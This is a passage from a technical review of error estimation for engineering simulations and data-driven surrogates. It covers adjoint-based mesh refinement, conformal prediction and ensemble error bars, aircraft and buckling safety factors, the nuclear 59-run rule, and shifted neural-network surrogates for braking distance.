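On a mesh, the engineer can split the estimate into a contribution from each cell. This is the basis of Becker and Rannacher's dual-weighted residual method ("dual" here means adjoint). A cell's contribution is its residual multiplied by the part of the adjoint that the current mesh can't represent. As Kast explains, a large but constant adjoint produces no output error, because even a coarse mesh can represent a constant.

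Becker, Chouly and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting loop in *Dual Weighted Residual-driven adaptive mesh refinement to enhance biomechanical simulations*. The program solves the original problem, approximates the adjoint in a finer space, and adds up the cells' contributions to estimate the error. If the estimate exceeds the tolerance, the program ranks the cells by the size of their contributions, refines the smallest group that accounts for a chosen share of the total, and starts again on the new mesh.

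One of Becker and colleagues' tests concerns a diseased coronary artery with a soft core inside tissue about 55 times stiffer. The quantity of interest is the displacement summed over a region relevant to rupture. On the initial mesh of 1,242 cells, the error was 38.3%, because the mesh didn't follow the edge of the soft core. After two rounds of refinement, the mesh had 2,079 cells and the error was 5.2%. Four more rounds increased the mesh to 15,028 cells but reduced the error only to 3.4%, so they recommend stopping after two.

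The saving can be larger in three dimensions. Kast reports a calculation of the drag on a wing near the speed of sound, in which adjoint-guided refinement needed fewer than a million unknowns. Refining every cell equally would have taken more than ten million for an accurate drag value, but this figure is a projection because the researchers could run only one uniform refinement. The final drag coefficient of about 0.0208 has a stated uncertainty of about 0.002, so "accurate" here means to within roughly 10%.

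Refining wherever the residual is large takes less computation than adjoint-based refinement because it needs no adjoint, but it can add cells in regions that hardly affect the output. In a drag calculation in *Adjoint-Based Error Estimation and Mesh Adaptation for Hybridized Discontinuous Galerkin Methods* (2013), both strategies worked well at first. Later the error stopped falling under residual-based refinement, while adjoint-based refinement kept converging.

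A smaller mesh doesn't always save time. *An Adaptive Framework for Robust Structural Shape Optimization under Uncertainty* (2026) compares an adaptive mesh of 29,162 to 43,288 unknowns with a uniformly fine one of 260,282. The total run time was similar, mainly because the program had to solve the adjoint problem repeatedly. Bruchhäuser, Margenberg and Bause (2026) treat this trade-off as a central question in *Goal-Oriented Space-Time Adaptivity for the Navier-Stokes Equations*, where they refine both the mesh and the time steps for unsteady flows.

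Engineers can also use the output error to decide which solutions a reduced-order model should store. *A Goal-Oriented Adaptive Sampling Procedure for Projection-Based Reduced-Order Models with Hyperreduction* (2025) does this for the lift on an aerofoil, with a tolerance of $10^{-4}$. At one test condition, ordinary greedy sampling reached an accurate lift value sooner because it had stored more solutions nearby. The goal-oriented method still met the tolerance without adding any solutions in that area.

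### Nonlinear problems and poor adjoints

The adjoint identity is exact only when the equations and the output are linear. Otherwise, the engineer linearizes both around the computed solution. This leaves a remainder that shrinks roughly with the square of the solution's error, so it is usually small once the solution is accurate.

But the remainder can also be the whole error. *A Note on the Reliability of Goal-Oriented Error Estimates* (Granzow, Bond and colleagues, 2025) proves this for outputs such as the energy stored in a structure. In the two-by-two example, the corresponding output is $u\cdot Au$. Its true value at $m=1$ is 1.4 and the reduced model gives 1.333, an error of 0.067. The adjoint of the linearised output is $2\hat u$, a multiple of the basis vector, so the estimate is zero. Solving for the adjoint on a finer mesh wouldn't change the estimate, because this adjoint is already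 exact.

Granzow and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a standard diffusion problem. The output was an energy of about 670, and the true error on a coarse mesh was 45.9, but the estimate was below $10^{-10}$. They acknowledge that an engineer may seldom want such an energy as the only output, but they also saw poor estimates for quantities measured over just part of a structure, which are common in practice.

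For a quadratic output, one can keep the remainder instead of dropping it. Klein and Ohlberger bound the error in the objective of their design optimisation by the usual product of adjoint and primal terms plus a constant times the square of the bound on the solution's error. This is a true bound, though the squared term can make it loose while the reduced model is still crude.

Linear estimates also understate the error when the adjoint is inaccurate. With an adjoint computed on a finer mesh, the estimate equals the difference between the outputs on the two meshes. If both meshes miss the same feature, such as a thin layer of high stress, the estimate is small even though the error is not. The usual guarantee assumes that the finer mesh's output error is at most a fraction $b$ of the coarser mesh's, with $b$ below 1. The true error is then at most the estimate divided by $1-b$, which is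 twice the estimate for $b=0.5$ and ten times for $b=0.9$. *A Posteriori Single- and Multi-Goal Error Control and Adaptivity* (2024) reports no known general way to check this assumption and cites cases in which it fails.

### Errors that cancel and outputs that change

Contributions to the output error can have opposite signs. In the two-by-two example they were −0.067 and 0.200, so their absolute values add up to twice the net error. Becker and colleagues use the signed sum to estimate the error and the absolute values to choose which cells to refine. In their simulation of blood flow through a narrowed artery with flexible walls, the signed estimate was between 0.69 and 1.47 times the error on four successive meshes, and was too small on the three coarsest. The sum of the absolute values was between 1.3 and 4.5 times the error.

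Errors that cancel at one condition may not cancel at another. The reduced model gave the exact value of twice the first component plus the second at $m=1$, but at $m=4$ it gives 1.0, while the true value is 1.18.

Errors can also cancel when engineers combine several outputs into one so that they need only a single adjoint. For example, an overestimate of lift may offset an underestimate of drag. Becker and colleagues prevent this by estimating the sign of each error from a higher-order solution and weighting the outputs so that their errors add together rather than cancel.

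An error estimate for one output gives little information about the error in another. The adjoint for the second component gives an error of 0.133 at $m=1$. The error in the first component is −0.067, and estimating it requires a different adjoint, (0.4, 0.2).

For a linear structure, the adjoint depends on the output but not on the load. An engineer who needs the stress at 50 points under 1,000 load cases can therefore use the same 50 adjoints for every case. Peak stress is harder because the peak can move from one load case to the next, and an adjoint for the expected location doesn't cover a higher peak elsewhere.

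### The error from a simpler physical model

The same identity can estimate the error from leaving out some of the physics. The engineer solves a simple model, puts its solution into the equations of a more detailed model, and weights the residual by an adjoint. Becker and colleagues describe a version that uses the simple model's adjoint, so the engineer doesn't have to solve the detailed model.

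Suppose the two unknowns in the example are displacements, and $m$ is the stiffness of an extra spring at the first point. The simple model leaves the spring out and predicts (1, 1). In the equations with a spring of stiffness 1 included, this prediction leaves a residual of (−1, 0). Using the simple model's adjoint, (0.333, 0.667), we estimate an error of −0.333 in the second displacement, while the true error is −0.2. The correction changes the prediction from 1 to 0.667, which is modestly closer to the correct value of 0.8.

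With a spring of stiffness 4, the correction makes the result worse. The true error is −0.364 but the estimate is −1.333, so the corrected displacement is −0.333, which has the wrong sign. Jha and Oden (2022), in *Goal-Oriented A-Posteriori Estimation of Model Error as an Aid to Parameter Estimation*, likewise stress that their method works only if the simple model's solution and adjoint are both close enough to those of the detailed model. They tested it on tumour growth, with a linear model standing in for a nonlinear one, and used the error estimates to infer the detailed model's parameters. Their more accurate estimates require solving extra linear problems based on the detailed equations.

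Engineers can also estimate the error region by region. *A duality-based optimization approach for model adaptivity in heterogeneous multiscale problems* (2016) uses these local estimates to adjust averaged models of finely structured materials in regions where the output is sensitive to the averaging. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) notes that adjoint methods are still most established for errors from the mesh.

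An engineer can only estimate the effect of physics that somebody has written into the detailed model. Finding the rest of the model's error requires a measurement. Becker and colleagues measured the force on a stretched silicone sheet as 20 newtons, and the force computed on a very fine mesh differed from this by 0.5%. The error from the mesh was 8.3% with 1,325 cells and 1.1% with 130,293, so in this case the mesh caused more error than the material law.

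## Error estimates for surrogates learned from data

The estimates in the last two sections need the reference model's equations. As Giacomini and Díez point out, many simulators are black boxes, such as commercial programs with secret source code, and an engineer sees only their inputs and outputs. The engineer therefore cannot compute a residual for a polynomial or neural network fitted to those outputs. The main evidence left is the surrogate's error on runs of the reference model left out of the fit.

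### Held-out tests and cross-validation

In a held-out test, the engineer sets aside some of the runs, often a fifth, fits the surrogate to the rest and measures its errors on the runs set aside. Cross-validation makes fuller use of a limited number of runs. The engineer splits them into, say, ten groups and fits ten surrogates, leaving out a different group each time, so that every run is predicted by a surrogate that wasn't fitted to it. These are the errors of ten slightly different surrogates, none of which is the final one.

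Both methods assume that future cases will come from the same distribution as the test cases. If they do, a held-out test gives an upper bound on how often large errors occur. Suppose 300 independent test runs all have errors below 5 MPa. If 1% of cases had larger errors, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such cases have errors above 5 MPa. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one case in a million has such an error would take about three million runs, which is impractical when the full model is slow enough to need a surrogate.

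A test of this kind doesn't show which cases have the large errors.

### Error bars from Gaussian processes and ensembles

A Gaussian process's 95% interval is the best estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, and it is correct if the real response behaves like a random draw from the assumed process, including its kernel. Suppose the prior standard deviation of a stress is 10 MPa and there is one training run. With a common kernel, the interval at a load 1 kN from that run is ±15.6 MPa if outputs stay correlated over about 1 kN, but ±6.4 MPa if they stay correlated over about 3 kN. The training data help to choose between 1 kN and 3 kN, but can't show that the choice still holds away from those data.

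An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The spread of their predictions serves as the error bar, on the assumption that the predictions differ where they are wrong, but all the networks can make a similar error. In the hard landing from the first section, the true stress was 500 MPa. If five networks all smooth out the peak and predict 298, 299, 300, 301 and 302 MPa, the 95% interval is about ±3 MPa, but the error is about 200 MPa.

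Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, tested such error bars on the pressure and friction over car bodies. They trained the models only on fastback cars. On new fastbacks, intervals meant to cover 95% of the true values covered 90% for a network with a Gaussian process as its last layer, 68% for an ensemble of five, and 51% for dropout, which repeats the prediction with random parts of one network switched off. The Gaussian process did best mainly because the model also learned the typical size of its own errors. The distance-based part of the Gaussian process made up only about a tenth of the standard deviation.

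Multiplying the standard deviations by factors fitted to 100 other fastbacks brought all three methods to about 95%. But a fixed factor can't correct for errors that grow faster than the error bars. On estate cars, the ensemble's pressure errors were 35% larger than on fastbacks, while its standard deviations were only 11% larger. In a separate crash study, the Gaussian process's errors on two of the seven test designs were 3.5 times those on the others, but its error bars were about the same width. Both designs were inside the sampled range.

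The error bar on drag needs to be calculated separately from the error bars at individual points. Drag sums contributions from the whole car body, so treating the errors at different points as independent makes most of them cancel. Tangsali and colleagues instead calculated the drag from each network in the ensemble, and the standard deviation was 15 to 22 times larger than under that assumption. Even the larger standard deviation didn't reliably identify the cars with the largest drag errors.

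### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out errors to construct an interval with guaranteed coverage, the share of new cases whose true value falls inside the interval. It requires no assumption about the surrogate or the shape of the error distribution.

Suppose an engineer has 99 calibration runs that were not used to fit the surrogate. The engineer takes the 95th smallest absolute error on these runs, say 6 MPa. The interval for any new case is then the surrogate's prediction plus or minus 6 MPa.

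To see why this works, add the new case's unknown error to the other 99. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error exactly when its rank is 95 or lower, and the probability of that is 95%. (Ties can only raise it.) With $n$ calibration runs and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the engineer takes the error with rank

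$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs, 95% coverage requires the largest error, and with fewer than 19 the method gives no finite interval. A miss rate of one in a million requires 999,999 runs.

The argument relies on exchangeability, which *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when the data points are reordered in any way. The 95% is an average over the possible sets of calibration runs. For any particular set of 99, the interval's actual coverage may be higher or lower, with about a one in twenty chance that it is below 91%.

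The guarantee holds on average across inputs, not for each input. Suppose the four calibration errors above 6 MPa all came from hard landings and ranged from 30 to 200 MPa. The interval for the next hard landing is still ±6 MPa and will probably miss the true stress, yet the 95% figure is correct because most landings are gentle. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that conformal intervals don't control errors outside the range of the calibration data. Engineers can let the interval's width vary, for example by dividing each error by a Gaussian process's standard deviation before sorting. The guarantee is still an average, but this often helps in the difficult cases.

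Engineers can also break exchangeability by accident. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) predicted the remaining life of jet engines from repeated sensor readings. When they kept all the readings from an engine together, constant-width conformal intervals covered 96% of cases on new engines. Coverage fell to 90% when they split the readings at random, so that the same engine appeared in both the training and calibration data. The random split also made the intervals about a quarter narrower, so they looked more precise even though they covered fewer cases.

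When each run takes a day, it is hard to set runs aside for calibration alone. A variant of conformal prediction called jackknife+ uses cross-validation errors instead, so every run serves for both fitting and calibration. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) cites it as a way to use data better and depend less on one particular split. However, its guarantee is weaker, because intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% are only proven to achieve at least 90%.

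### Estimating the error at each query

If neither the reference model nor the surrogate changes too fast, the error at a new input $x$ can't be much larger than the known error at a nearby run $x_0$. Let $L$ and $\hat L$ be the largest rates at which the reference model and the surrogate change. The triangle inequality gives

$$E(x)\le E(x_0)+(L+\hat L)\,|x-x_0|$$

Suppose the predicted and true stresses each change by at most $L$ = 3 MPa per kilonewton of load, and the surrogate's error at 50 kN is 2 MPa. The error can grow by at most 6 MPa per kilonewton, so at 55 kN it is at most 2 + 6 × 5 = 32 MPa. This is a true error bound, but engineers rarely know $L$, and using the worst-case rate usually makes the bound too loose to be useful.

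*GeoQ* (Nguyen, Serino and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second term with one learned from data. The method splits the training runs into clusters, leaves out one cluster at a time and trains a temporary surrogate on the rest. For each run left out, it records how much larger the error is than at the nearest remaining run. A second network learns to predict the 95th percentile of this increase from the direction and distance to the nearest run and how sparse the data are. The error estimate for a new case is the nearest run's error plus the predicted increase. GeoQ also labels a case "safe" if the case's position relative to the data resembles the positions in the calibration examples.

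In one test, networks were trained on the middle half of a function's range and tested on all of it. The target coverage was 95%, but conformal prediction and an ensemble each reached 49%, and GeoQ reached 80%. A Gaussian process reached 100%, but it was a different surrogate, with a relative error of 9% compared with about 90% for the networks. GeoQ labelled 58% of the test points safe and covered all of them, which implies that it covered only about 53% of the rest.

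A "safe" label from GeoQ isn't a guarantee. On weather forecasts, GeoQ labelled every test case safe and had 90% coverage, slightly less than conformal prediction's 92%. Coverage also depends on how the engineer sets up the calibration. On a chaotic equation, using two clusters instead of five lowered coverage from 87% to 55%. Nguyen and colleagues call the safety criterion empirical and leave its connection to coverage for future work.

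### Beyond the training range

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, including the strength of concrete, the resistance of yacht hulls and the output of a power plant. They tested each method under the training conditions, conditions that overlapped with them, and new conditions, such as concrete older than any in the training data. The table gives average results for four of the methods, all with a target of 95%. The last column gives the average interval width as a share of the output's range.

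| Method | Coverage, training conditions | Coverage, overlapping conditions | Coverage, new conditions | Width, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal, scaled by a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |

The intervals with the best coverage in new conditions were often too wide to be informative. On data from a ship's gas turbine, a Gaussian process covered every case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the output's whole range. Surrogates built from decision trees extrapolated poorly because they return a constant beyond the last training value. Two of them, trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing, predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, where the true average was 25.4 kWh/m². The tree-based intervals covered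 at most 4% of those cases.

Tuning didn't solve the problem, because settings that did better on held-out data from the training conditions were no more likely to do better in new conditions. Changing only the kernel raised a Gaussian process's coverage from 8% to 48% on the heating data and lowered it from 100% to 80% on the turbine data.

One method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new case and abstains when too few do. On the five datasets that required extrapolation, it abstained on 98% of cases, which Lawal and colleagues consider the right response. They conclude that any guarantee beyond the data has to come from physics, new measurements or a decision not to predict.

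### When a small residual means a small error

The governing equations can provide a guarantee on the error if the surrogate predicts a whole solution. For example, a physics-informed neural network might predict the temperature at every point of a rod, with training that penalises violations of the heat equation. The engineer can then substitute the prediction for any new case into the equation and calculate a residual. If a network predicts only the peak temperature, the engineer can't calculate a residual from its output, even when the equation is known.

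For the rod of length 1 from the section on the ASME standards, with $-u''=q$ and both ends at zero, the network's error is at most $\varepsilon/8$ if it matches the end temperatures exactly and its residual is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. The engineer must check the ends as well as the residual, because adding 50 degrees to the whole prediction leaves $u''$ and the residual unchanged. Training usually evaluates the residual only at sampled points, and the residual may be large between them.

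The equation must also be stable, as in the residual-based bounds for reduced-order models. For the vibration equation $-u''-k^2u=q$, a residual of $\varepsilon\sin(\pi x)$ produces an error of size $\varepsilon/(\pi^2-k^2)$. That is about $0.1\varepsilon$ for $k=0$ but $101\varepsilon$ for $k^2=0.999\pi^2$, close to resonance. Tangsali and colleagues mention conformal methods that use residuals as calibration scores, but calibrating the residual doesn't remove the need for a stability constant.

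### Whether the inputs are the right ones

All the purely statistical methods take the surrogate's list of inputs as given. Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors*, argue that this limits what any test can show. When a model is built from known mechanisms, there is reason to believe that its inputs are necessary and sufficient to determine the output. If they are, patients with similar inputs should have similar outcomes in any hospital, and tests spread across the input range support using the model throughout that range. There is no such reason for a predictor learned purely from data. Some factor outside its inputs may differ at the next hospital, so it is credible only under the conditions its test sets cover.

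Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of ML predictors*, explain that a developer may leave out a quantity that affects the output because it was "silent" in the training data, meaning that it hardly varied there.

A similar failure occurred with one of Lawal and colleagues' datasets, on which they trained models to infer carbon monoxide levels from a cheap roadside sensor, using readings from before December. For each input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range. Yet the Gaussian process's 95% intervals covered only 69% to 74% of cases in each month from December to March. Winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor had changed how its signals related to the gas, which no check on the inputs alone could have revealed.

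Viceconti and colleagues propose approving such a predictor for a narrow use at first, provided the developer retests it periodically in widely different settings. Good results would justify a broader use. Retesting would have caught the sensor's failure quickly, since at 70% coverage about 6 of every 20 comparisons fall outside the interval instead of 1. Retesting is much less useful against rare errors, which may harm someone before they appear in a test. Aldieri and colleagues suggest an additional safety layer that compares each new patient with the training population and rejects unfamiliar cases. This layer has to record quantities that the predictor doesn't use.

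A learned surrogate for a simulator arguably has an advantage, because the simulator's output depends only on its inputs. The engineer therefore knows every input and can sample its whole range. Viceconti and colleagues give an example of this kind, which they call a special case, in which the surrogate imitates a simulation of the strain in a thigh bone during a fall. Its largest error on held-out cases was 1,282 microstrains, just within the limit of 1,300. Developers can still lose this advantage by dropping inputs. In this example, a preliminary analysis found that only seven of the 34 numbers describing the bone's shape and density were necessary for that training set.

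The defender can also point out that mechanistic models leave things out, as the softball model left out the ball's surface. Viceconti and colleagues concede that mechanistic models can rarely rule out an unknown bias and may also need retesting. Their objection therefore applies in full to a predictor fitted directly to measurements, but for a surrogate of a simulator it applies mainly to how well the simulator matches reality.

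## Safety factors and deliberately conservative surrogates

Engineers keep a margin between the predicted value and the limit because some error remains however carefully they estimate it. They do this by making parts stronger than the calculation requires or by using deliberately pessimistic predictions.

### The factor of 1.5 on aircraft loads

The limit load is the largest load that engineers expect a structure to meet in service. Section 25.303 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires manufacturers of large airplanes to multiply this load by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load without breaking. The online edition (eCFR) still contained the rule in July 2026.

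Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, define the margin of safety as what is left after applying the factor:

$$\text{margin of safety}=\frac{\text{load the part can carry}}{1.5\times\text{limit load}}-1$$

With a required safety factor of 1.5, a bracket that has a limit load of 100 kN and breaks at 165 kN has a margin of safety of 0.10. A bracket with a margin of zero would only just pass.

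The safety factor of 1.5 came from flying experience rather than calculation. According to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, the US Army Air Corps introduced it in 1930, at first only for tail loads, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. Engineers kept it because airplanes whose designs implied a factor of about 1.5 were flying safely. The factor for tail loads was already in place when the Air Corps began using the aluminium alloy in question, which is evidence against the popular story that 1.5 came from the ratio of the alloy's breaking strength to its yield strength.

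Zipay and colleagues say that the factor of 1.5 allows for loads above the limit load, for the extra bending those loads cause, and for parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They insist that it doesn't cover errors in the structural model. Larsen and Raju describe its historical purpose more broadly, as an allowance for uncertainties and unknowns, although Larsen co-wrote both papers. Since nobody can say how much of the 1.5 is available to cover a surrogate's error, an engineer should add the error bound to the predicted stress before applying the factor. For example, if a surrogate predicts a stress of 250 MPa at limit load, with an error bound of 12 MPa, in a part that breaks at 400 MPa, adding the bound reduces the margin of safety from 0.067 to 0.018, and the part still passes.

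A larger safety factor makes the aircraft heavier. Zipay and colleagues estimate that reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save 4% of the structural weight, using a formula fitted to aluminium airplanes built between 1930 and 1950. They also give a simple model of the risk, in which loads follow a normal distribution and every part breaks at exactly the ultimate load. If the limit load is three standard deviations from a mean of zero, the chance that a load breaks the part is 3.4 in a million with a factor of 1.5 and about four times as high, 13 in a million, with 1.4. Real loads and strengths don't follow the model exactly.

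### Knockdown factors for buckling

A thin-walled cylinder under compression, such as a rocket's fuel tank, can buckle far below the load classical theory predicts. NASA's monograph SP-8007, *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders*, first published in 1965 and last revised in 2020, reports that some cylinders buckled at about 10% of the predicted load. Even nominally identical cylinders buckled at widely different loads. Researchers later traced most of the discrepancy to small dents and waves in the cylinder walls. Before anyone could calculate the effect of these imperfections, designers drew a curve under the test results and multiplied the theoretical load by the value on that curve, called the knockdown factor.

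Hilburger, in *Developing the Next Generation Shell Buckling Design Factors and Technologies*, gives the formula for compression. For a plain cylinder of radius $R$ and wall thickness $t$, it reduces to

$$\gamma=1-0.901\left(1-e^{-\sqrt{R/t}/16}\right)$$

The factor is 0.58 for a cylinder whose radius is 100 times its thickness and 0.32 for one whose radius is 500 times its thickness. At 0.32, a cylinder with a theoretical buckling load of 1,000 kN is assumed to carry only 320 kN.

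The curve is based mainly on about 200 compression tests and 145 bending tests from 1928 to 1960. NASA now considers the factors overly conservative for modern structures, because the old cylinders were made with outdated processes. For some structures there was hardly any evidence; for example, the recommendation for unstiffened cylinders made of layered or composite materials is based on tests of twelve cylinders.

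A lower bound also depends heavily on the worst test, even if something was wrong with that test. For cylinders with stiffening ribs, SP-8007 gave a factor of 0.75, while another NASA report from the same period gave 0.65. Hilburger explains that the two reports used different sets of tests and recommends discarding two of the test series because their results look anomalous. One series gave buckling loads about 20% below those of very similar cylinders tested in the same facility. Some tests could instead lead to a factor that is too high for other designs, because the skin between the ribs buckled first, which may have made the cylinders less sensitive to dents.

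Engineers can now calculate the buckling load directly. NASA reports that nonlinear simulations generally come within 5% of the measured load if engineers have carefully measured the cylinder's shape, supports and load distribution. Designers don't have those measurements before the cylinder is built, which is one reason the old factors are still used. Kwapien (2026), in a thesis on propellant tanks, finds that designers still rely on empirical factors from older structures or from tests without internal pressure.

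### Replacing fixed factors with reliability targets

Neither the 1.5 nor the knockdown factor comes with a probability of failure. Hilburger lists this among the main limitations of the buckling factors. The same factor can also give very different levels of safety. Larsen and Raju use a reliability index that depends on the mean strength $R_m$, the mean load $Q_m$ and their coefficients of variation, $V_R$ and $V_Q$ (standard deviation divided by mean):

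$$\beta=\frac{\ln(R_m/Q_m)}{\sqrt{V_R^2+V_Q^2}}$$

Two parts whose average strength is twice the average load can have very different failure probabilities. If strength varies by 10% and load by 15%, the reliability index is 3.8 and the failure probability is about 1 in 17,000. If strength varies by 20% and load by 25%, the index is 2.2 and the probability is about 1 in 66.

Civil engineers deal with this by using several factors instead of one. Their method, load and resistance factor design, multiplies each load by a factor that reflects its uncertainty and reduces the strength by another. In one standard US combination, the weight of a building is multiplied by 1.2 and the load on its floors by 1.6, because the floor load is harder to predict. Committees chose the factors so that typical structures reach a target reliability. For buildings, the highest acceptable probability of failure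 ranges from about 1 in 8,000 a year, where little is at stake and failure would be gradual, to 1 in 10 million a year for essential facilities.

Larsen and Raju want aerospace engineers to adopt this method because it moves material to where the uncertainty is greatest. The Space Shuttle programme did something similar for its lightweight external tank, which was 6,000 pounds lighter than its predecessor. Part of the saving came from using a safety factor of 1.25 for steady, highly predictable loads and keeping 1.4 for other loads.

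To adopt reliability-based design, NASA or the FAA would first have to state an acceptable probability of structural failure, and Larsen and Raju knew of no NASA requirement that did. Calibrating the factors took seven years of research for steel buildings and reportedly a decade for offshore platforms. The committees also judged the right level of reliability partly by looking at structures built under the old rules, so the new method relies partly on experience with the old ones. The reliability targets apply to structures without errors, so, like the factor of 1.5, they don't cover a mistaken model. In 1978 Muller and Schmid, two US Air Force engineers, predicted that reliability methods would spread but that airframe designers would still need some factor of safety, a prediction that has so far been right for large airplanes.

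### The 95/95 criterion and the 59-run rule

Nuclear engineers state their safety margin as a probability. Section 4.4 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Standard Review Plan calls for a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that no film of steam will insulate the hottest fuel rod and let it overheat during normal operation or foreseeable disturbances. For loss-of-coolant accidents, section 50.46 of the federal nuclear regulations requires a "high level of probability" that results stay within limits, including a maximum fuel cladding temperature of 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). In Regulatory Guide 1.157, published in 1989, the commission accepts 95% as high enough.

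The first percentage is the share of possible cases that the stated value covers. The second allows for the chance that the engineer's sample of those cases was unusually favorable.

An accident simulation can take many hours, so engineers want as few runs as possible. They draw the uncertain inputs at random, run the simulation 59 times and report the largest result. To see why 59 runs are enough, let $T$ be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below. The largest result falls short of $T$ only if every run does, and the probability of that is

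$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.048$$

The largest of 59 results is therefore at least $T$ with a confidence of just over 95%. With 58 runs, the confidence would be 94.9%. Samuel Wilks published the underlying theory in 1941. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs.

The previous section applied the same reasoning to 300 held-out tests, except that the engineer now takes the threshold from the results instead of choosing it in advance. The engineer must still fix the number of runs beforehand. If an engineer dislikes the first result, runs another 59 cases and reports the lower of the two maxima, there is a 9.5% chance that the reported value is below $T$.

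The largest of 59 results is also usually higher than necessary, since on average it lies above 98.3% of cases. More runs reduce this excess a little, because with 93 runs the engineer can report the second-largest result at the same confidence. With a fast surrogate, the engineer can run a million cases and locate $T$ almost exactly, but then has to add the surrogate's error. In either case, the 95% covers only the uncertainties the engineer put into the simulation. It gives no limit on how hot the remaining 5% of cases could get.

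### Comparing the margin with the uncertainty

US nuclear weapons laboratories could no longer test a complete weapon, so in the early 2000s they developed a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The margin $M$ is the distance between the predicted performance and the requirement, and $U$ is the uncertainty in that distance. The design passes if $M/U$ is well above 1.

Suppose a surrogate predicts a stress of 340 MPa in a part with a limit of 400 MPa, so $M$ is 60 MPa. At 95% confidence, the engineer puts the numerical uncertainty at 10 MPa, the uncertainty from the inputs at 25, from the physical model at 20 and from the surrogate at 10. If these are independent,

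$$U=\sqrt{10^2+25^2+20^2+10^2}=35\ \text{MPa},\qquad \frac{M}{U}=\frac{60}{35}\approx 1.7$$

The part passes. If the same prediction applied to a landing outside the validation domain, where the engineer can only bound the model's error to within 60 MPa, $U$ would rise to 67 MPa and the ratio would fall to 0.9. The part would then fail the check, although neither the predicted stress nor the margin has changed.

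The ratio is hard to interpret unless the engineer also states how $U$ was calculated. If $U$ were one standard deviation instead of two, the first ratio would be 3.4 for the same evidence. Converting the ratio into a probability is harder still, because the result depends on the assumed distribution. The margin of 60 MPa is 3.4 standard deviations, which gives about a 0.03% chance of exceeding the limit with a normal distribution, but up to 8% with other distributions that have the same mean and standard deviation. Schroeder, Hund and Kittinger, in *The Need for Credibility Guidance for Analyses Quantifying Margin and Uncertainty*, point out that assuming a normal distribution often has little effect on estimates of an average but can greatly affect estimates of rare extremes. They propose that analysts report, alongside the ratio, how they interpreted the requirement, how good the data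 are, what the model assumes, and how they fitted and validated it. Without this, they argue, decision-makers may trust a result more than they should, or judge it by who presents it.

### Shifting a surrogate to the safe side

Engineers can also build the margin into the surrogate. A system that warns pilots about overrunning the runway has to predict the braking distance during the approach, and the manufacturer's physical model may be too large and slow for the onboard computer. A neural network can replace that model, but overestimating the distance may lead the crew to give up a safe landing, whereas underestimating it may result in the aircraft running off the end of the runway.

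In *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (2020), Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta call a surrogate safe if it overestimates its reference model with high probability. To make a surrogate safe, they compare it with the reference model on a set of calibration cases, find the largest underestimate and add that amount to every later prediction.

The engineer chooses the shift after seeing the calibration cases, then uses the same cases to show that the shift is large enough. Bernstein's inequality, a standard way to bound the rate of underestimates, does not apply because it assumes that the surrogate was fixed beforehand. The researchers therefore proved a version that holds for all possible shifts at once, including the one the engineer picks.

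*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) reports results from an industrial application at Airbus, with 544,000 training cases and 181,000 each for calibration and testing. A conventionally trained network had a mean squared error of 5.3 but underestimated the braking distance in 55% of cases. After the predictions were shifted upward, at most one test case in 100,000 was an underestimate. The guaranteed bound was weaker, at most 1 in 2,500, with a one in a billion chance that it fails because the calibration cases were unrepresentative.

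For this shift, the argument behind the 59-run rule gives a better guarantee than the researchers' theorem. The shift equals the largest of 181,000 observed underestimates. If more than 1 case in 8,700 had a larger underestimate, the chance of finding none among the calibration cases would be below one in a billion. The theorem is more general because it also covers smaller shifts that leave some underestimates.

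Shifting made the predictions much less accurate. The researchers tried to limit this by building an estimate of the eventual shift into the loss function used for training. The resulting network had a mean squared error of 94 after shifting, compared with 112 and 142 for networks trained in other ways. The corresponding root-mean-square errors were 9.7, 10.6 and 11.9, while the conventional network's was 2.3 before the shift.

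The guarantee covers how often the surrogate underestimates, but not by how much. Like conformal prediction, it depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Ducoffe warns that the result is hard to interpret if engineers sample uniformly from a range they chose themselves. With six inputs, a region that spans 27% of each input's range fills only about 1/2,600 of the total volume. The surrogate could be too low throughout that region and still meet the guarantee, even if most landings on wet runways fall in that region.

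### Guaranteed overestimates with majoring points

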